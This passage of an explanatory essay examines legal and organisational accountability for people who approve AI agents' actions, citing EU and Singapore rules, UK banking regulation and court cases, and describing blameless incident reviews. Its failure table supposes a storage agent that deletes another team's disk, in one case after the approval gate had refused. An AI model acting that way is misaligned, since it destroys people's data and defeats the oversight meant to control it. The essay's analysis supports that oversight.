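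Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act place duties on providers and on organisations that use AI, but they do not make an individual overseer personally liable for a bad outcome. However, IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely people followed the instructions for using it.

Singapore's guidance addresses agents more directly. In a framework quoted in the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), the country's technology regulator asks organisations to "define significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval". The framework gives four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Unlike the AI Act, it is not legislation.

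The Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides responsibility for oversight. Developers should build ways for an agent to pause and ask for a decision, and organisations that use the agent should decide when it must. If an agent hands work to other agents, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should maintain oversight across the chain. Bengio and colleagues also endorse relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. They say little about liability and describe methods for attributing responsibility for agents' failures as "still nascent".

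Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, is a more developed model. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can act against the manager, but they must show that the manager failed to take steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Most other staff must act with "due skill, care and diligence".

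Regulators applied the regime after a failed computer migration at the bank TSB in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts. They fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not obtained enough assurance that the main supplier was ready. He had the authority to demand better evidence before the migration went ahead. His closest counterpart at a bank that uses an approval gate for an AI agent would be the executive in charge of the gate, rather than the engineer who answered one request.

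### How courts might divide liability

It is not yet settled how a court would divide liability between an organisation and an employee who approved an agent's action, but older law and a few cases about automated systems give some indication.

In many countries, an employer must compensate people whom its employees negligently harm in the course of their work. The employer may then have a claim against the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court let an employer recover compensation from a lorry driver who had negligently injured a colleague. The decision was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. An approver who makes an honest mistake may therefore be legally liable but is unlikely to have to pay, at least in Britain.

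Companies have had little success in shifting liability to their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, so the tribunal did not have to divide liability between the airline and an approver.

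In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida divided fault for a fatal crash between Tesla and a driver who was supervising its Autopilot system and had reached for a dropped phone. It assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The driver was Tesla's customer, not its employee, so the case is only a rough guide to workplace cases.

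The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is closer to what Elish describes. An Uber self-driving test car hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road. American accident investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for assessing risk inadequately and doing too little to counter the complacency that automation causes. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family.

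In that case, Vasquez took the criminal blame and the company paid. Her conduct was far worse than a hurried approval, and criminal charges are often harder to prove against a company than against an individual. Even so, a person at the end of an automated process can face punishment for a failure that the company's choices helped cause.

### What an approval tells an incident review

After an incident, reviewers may be tempted to read "approved" as proof that the approver was careless. How strong that evidence is depends on how well the gate works. Suppose a share *q* of approvers are careless and approve everything, while careful ones catch a share *c* of harmful requests. If someone has approved a harmful request, the chance that they were careless is

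*q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *c*)]

If one approver in five is careless, the results are:

| Careful approvers' catch rate | Chance that this approver was careless |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | 22% |
| 45.0% | 31% |
| 75.8% | 51% |
| 95.0% | 83% |

At the lowest catch rate, the approval is almost no evidence that the approver was careless, because careful people would usually have approved the request too. It is better evidence that the gate does not work. If careful people catch 95% of harmful requests at a gate, the same approval is a good reason to ask what the approver was doing. The first three rates are averages over all participants in the experiments described earlier, so careful people alone may do somewhat better.

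A review can test this by showing the saved screen to other qualified approvers who do not know what happened. The review should mix it with ordinary requests, since people who know that the disk held the quarterly accounts will find the warning signs obvious. If eight of ten colleagues also approve the deletion, Nair's decision was probably typical, and replacing her would achieve little. If nine of ten refuse, the review should ask whether she was tired, untrained, under pressure or not reading the requests.

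For the rest of the system, Baum and colleagues offer a useful way to sort failures by who has to answer for them. Applied to the storage agent, it looks like this:

| Failure | Example | Who should answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | No rule required approval before the agent deleted another team's data | The person who wrote the rules |
| Translation | The rule existed, but the software did not apply it to deletions made by a script | The gate's developer or supplier |
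| Compliance | The agent deleted the disk after the gate had refused | The gate's developer or supplier |
| Inspection | Nobody read the log of earlier mistaken deletions | The person assigned to read it, or the supplier if the log was unreadable |

Baum and colleagues designed these categories for agents that work under rules set in advance. A review of an approval gate also has to cover the approver's judgement of the particular request. Reviewers should ask how many requests the approver had that day, what the approver would have needed to see, and whether earlier refusals had got the approver into trouble. If the action was delayed, they should also find out when the approver first noticed the request.

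Approvers will answer these questions honestly only if doing so does not put their jobs at risk. Many software teams therefore hold "blameless" reviews, which look for causes and improvements and leave discipline aside. The company should separately investigate any signs of dishonesty, such as an engineer using a colleague's login to approve their own request.

Reviews should cover near misses too. Amazon says its "Correction of Error" process examines incidents regardless of their effect on customers. At an approval gate, near misses would include harmful requests caught at the last moment and deletions reversed in time. These cases are more common than disasters, and the people involved have less reason to be defensive.

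The review should give each repair an owner and a deadline, and the company should then test the changed gate with planted requests. It should also share its findings with the people who were harmed. The finance team is entitled to know why its accounts disappeared, and may be able to name other disks that only look unused.
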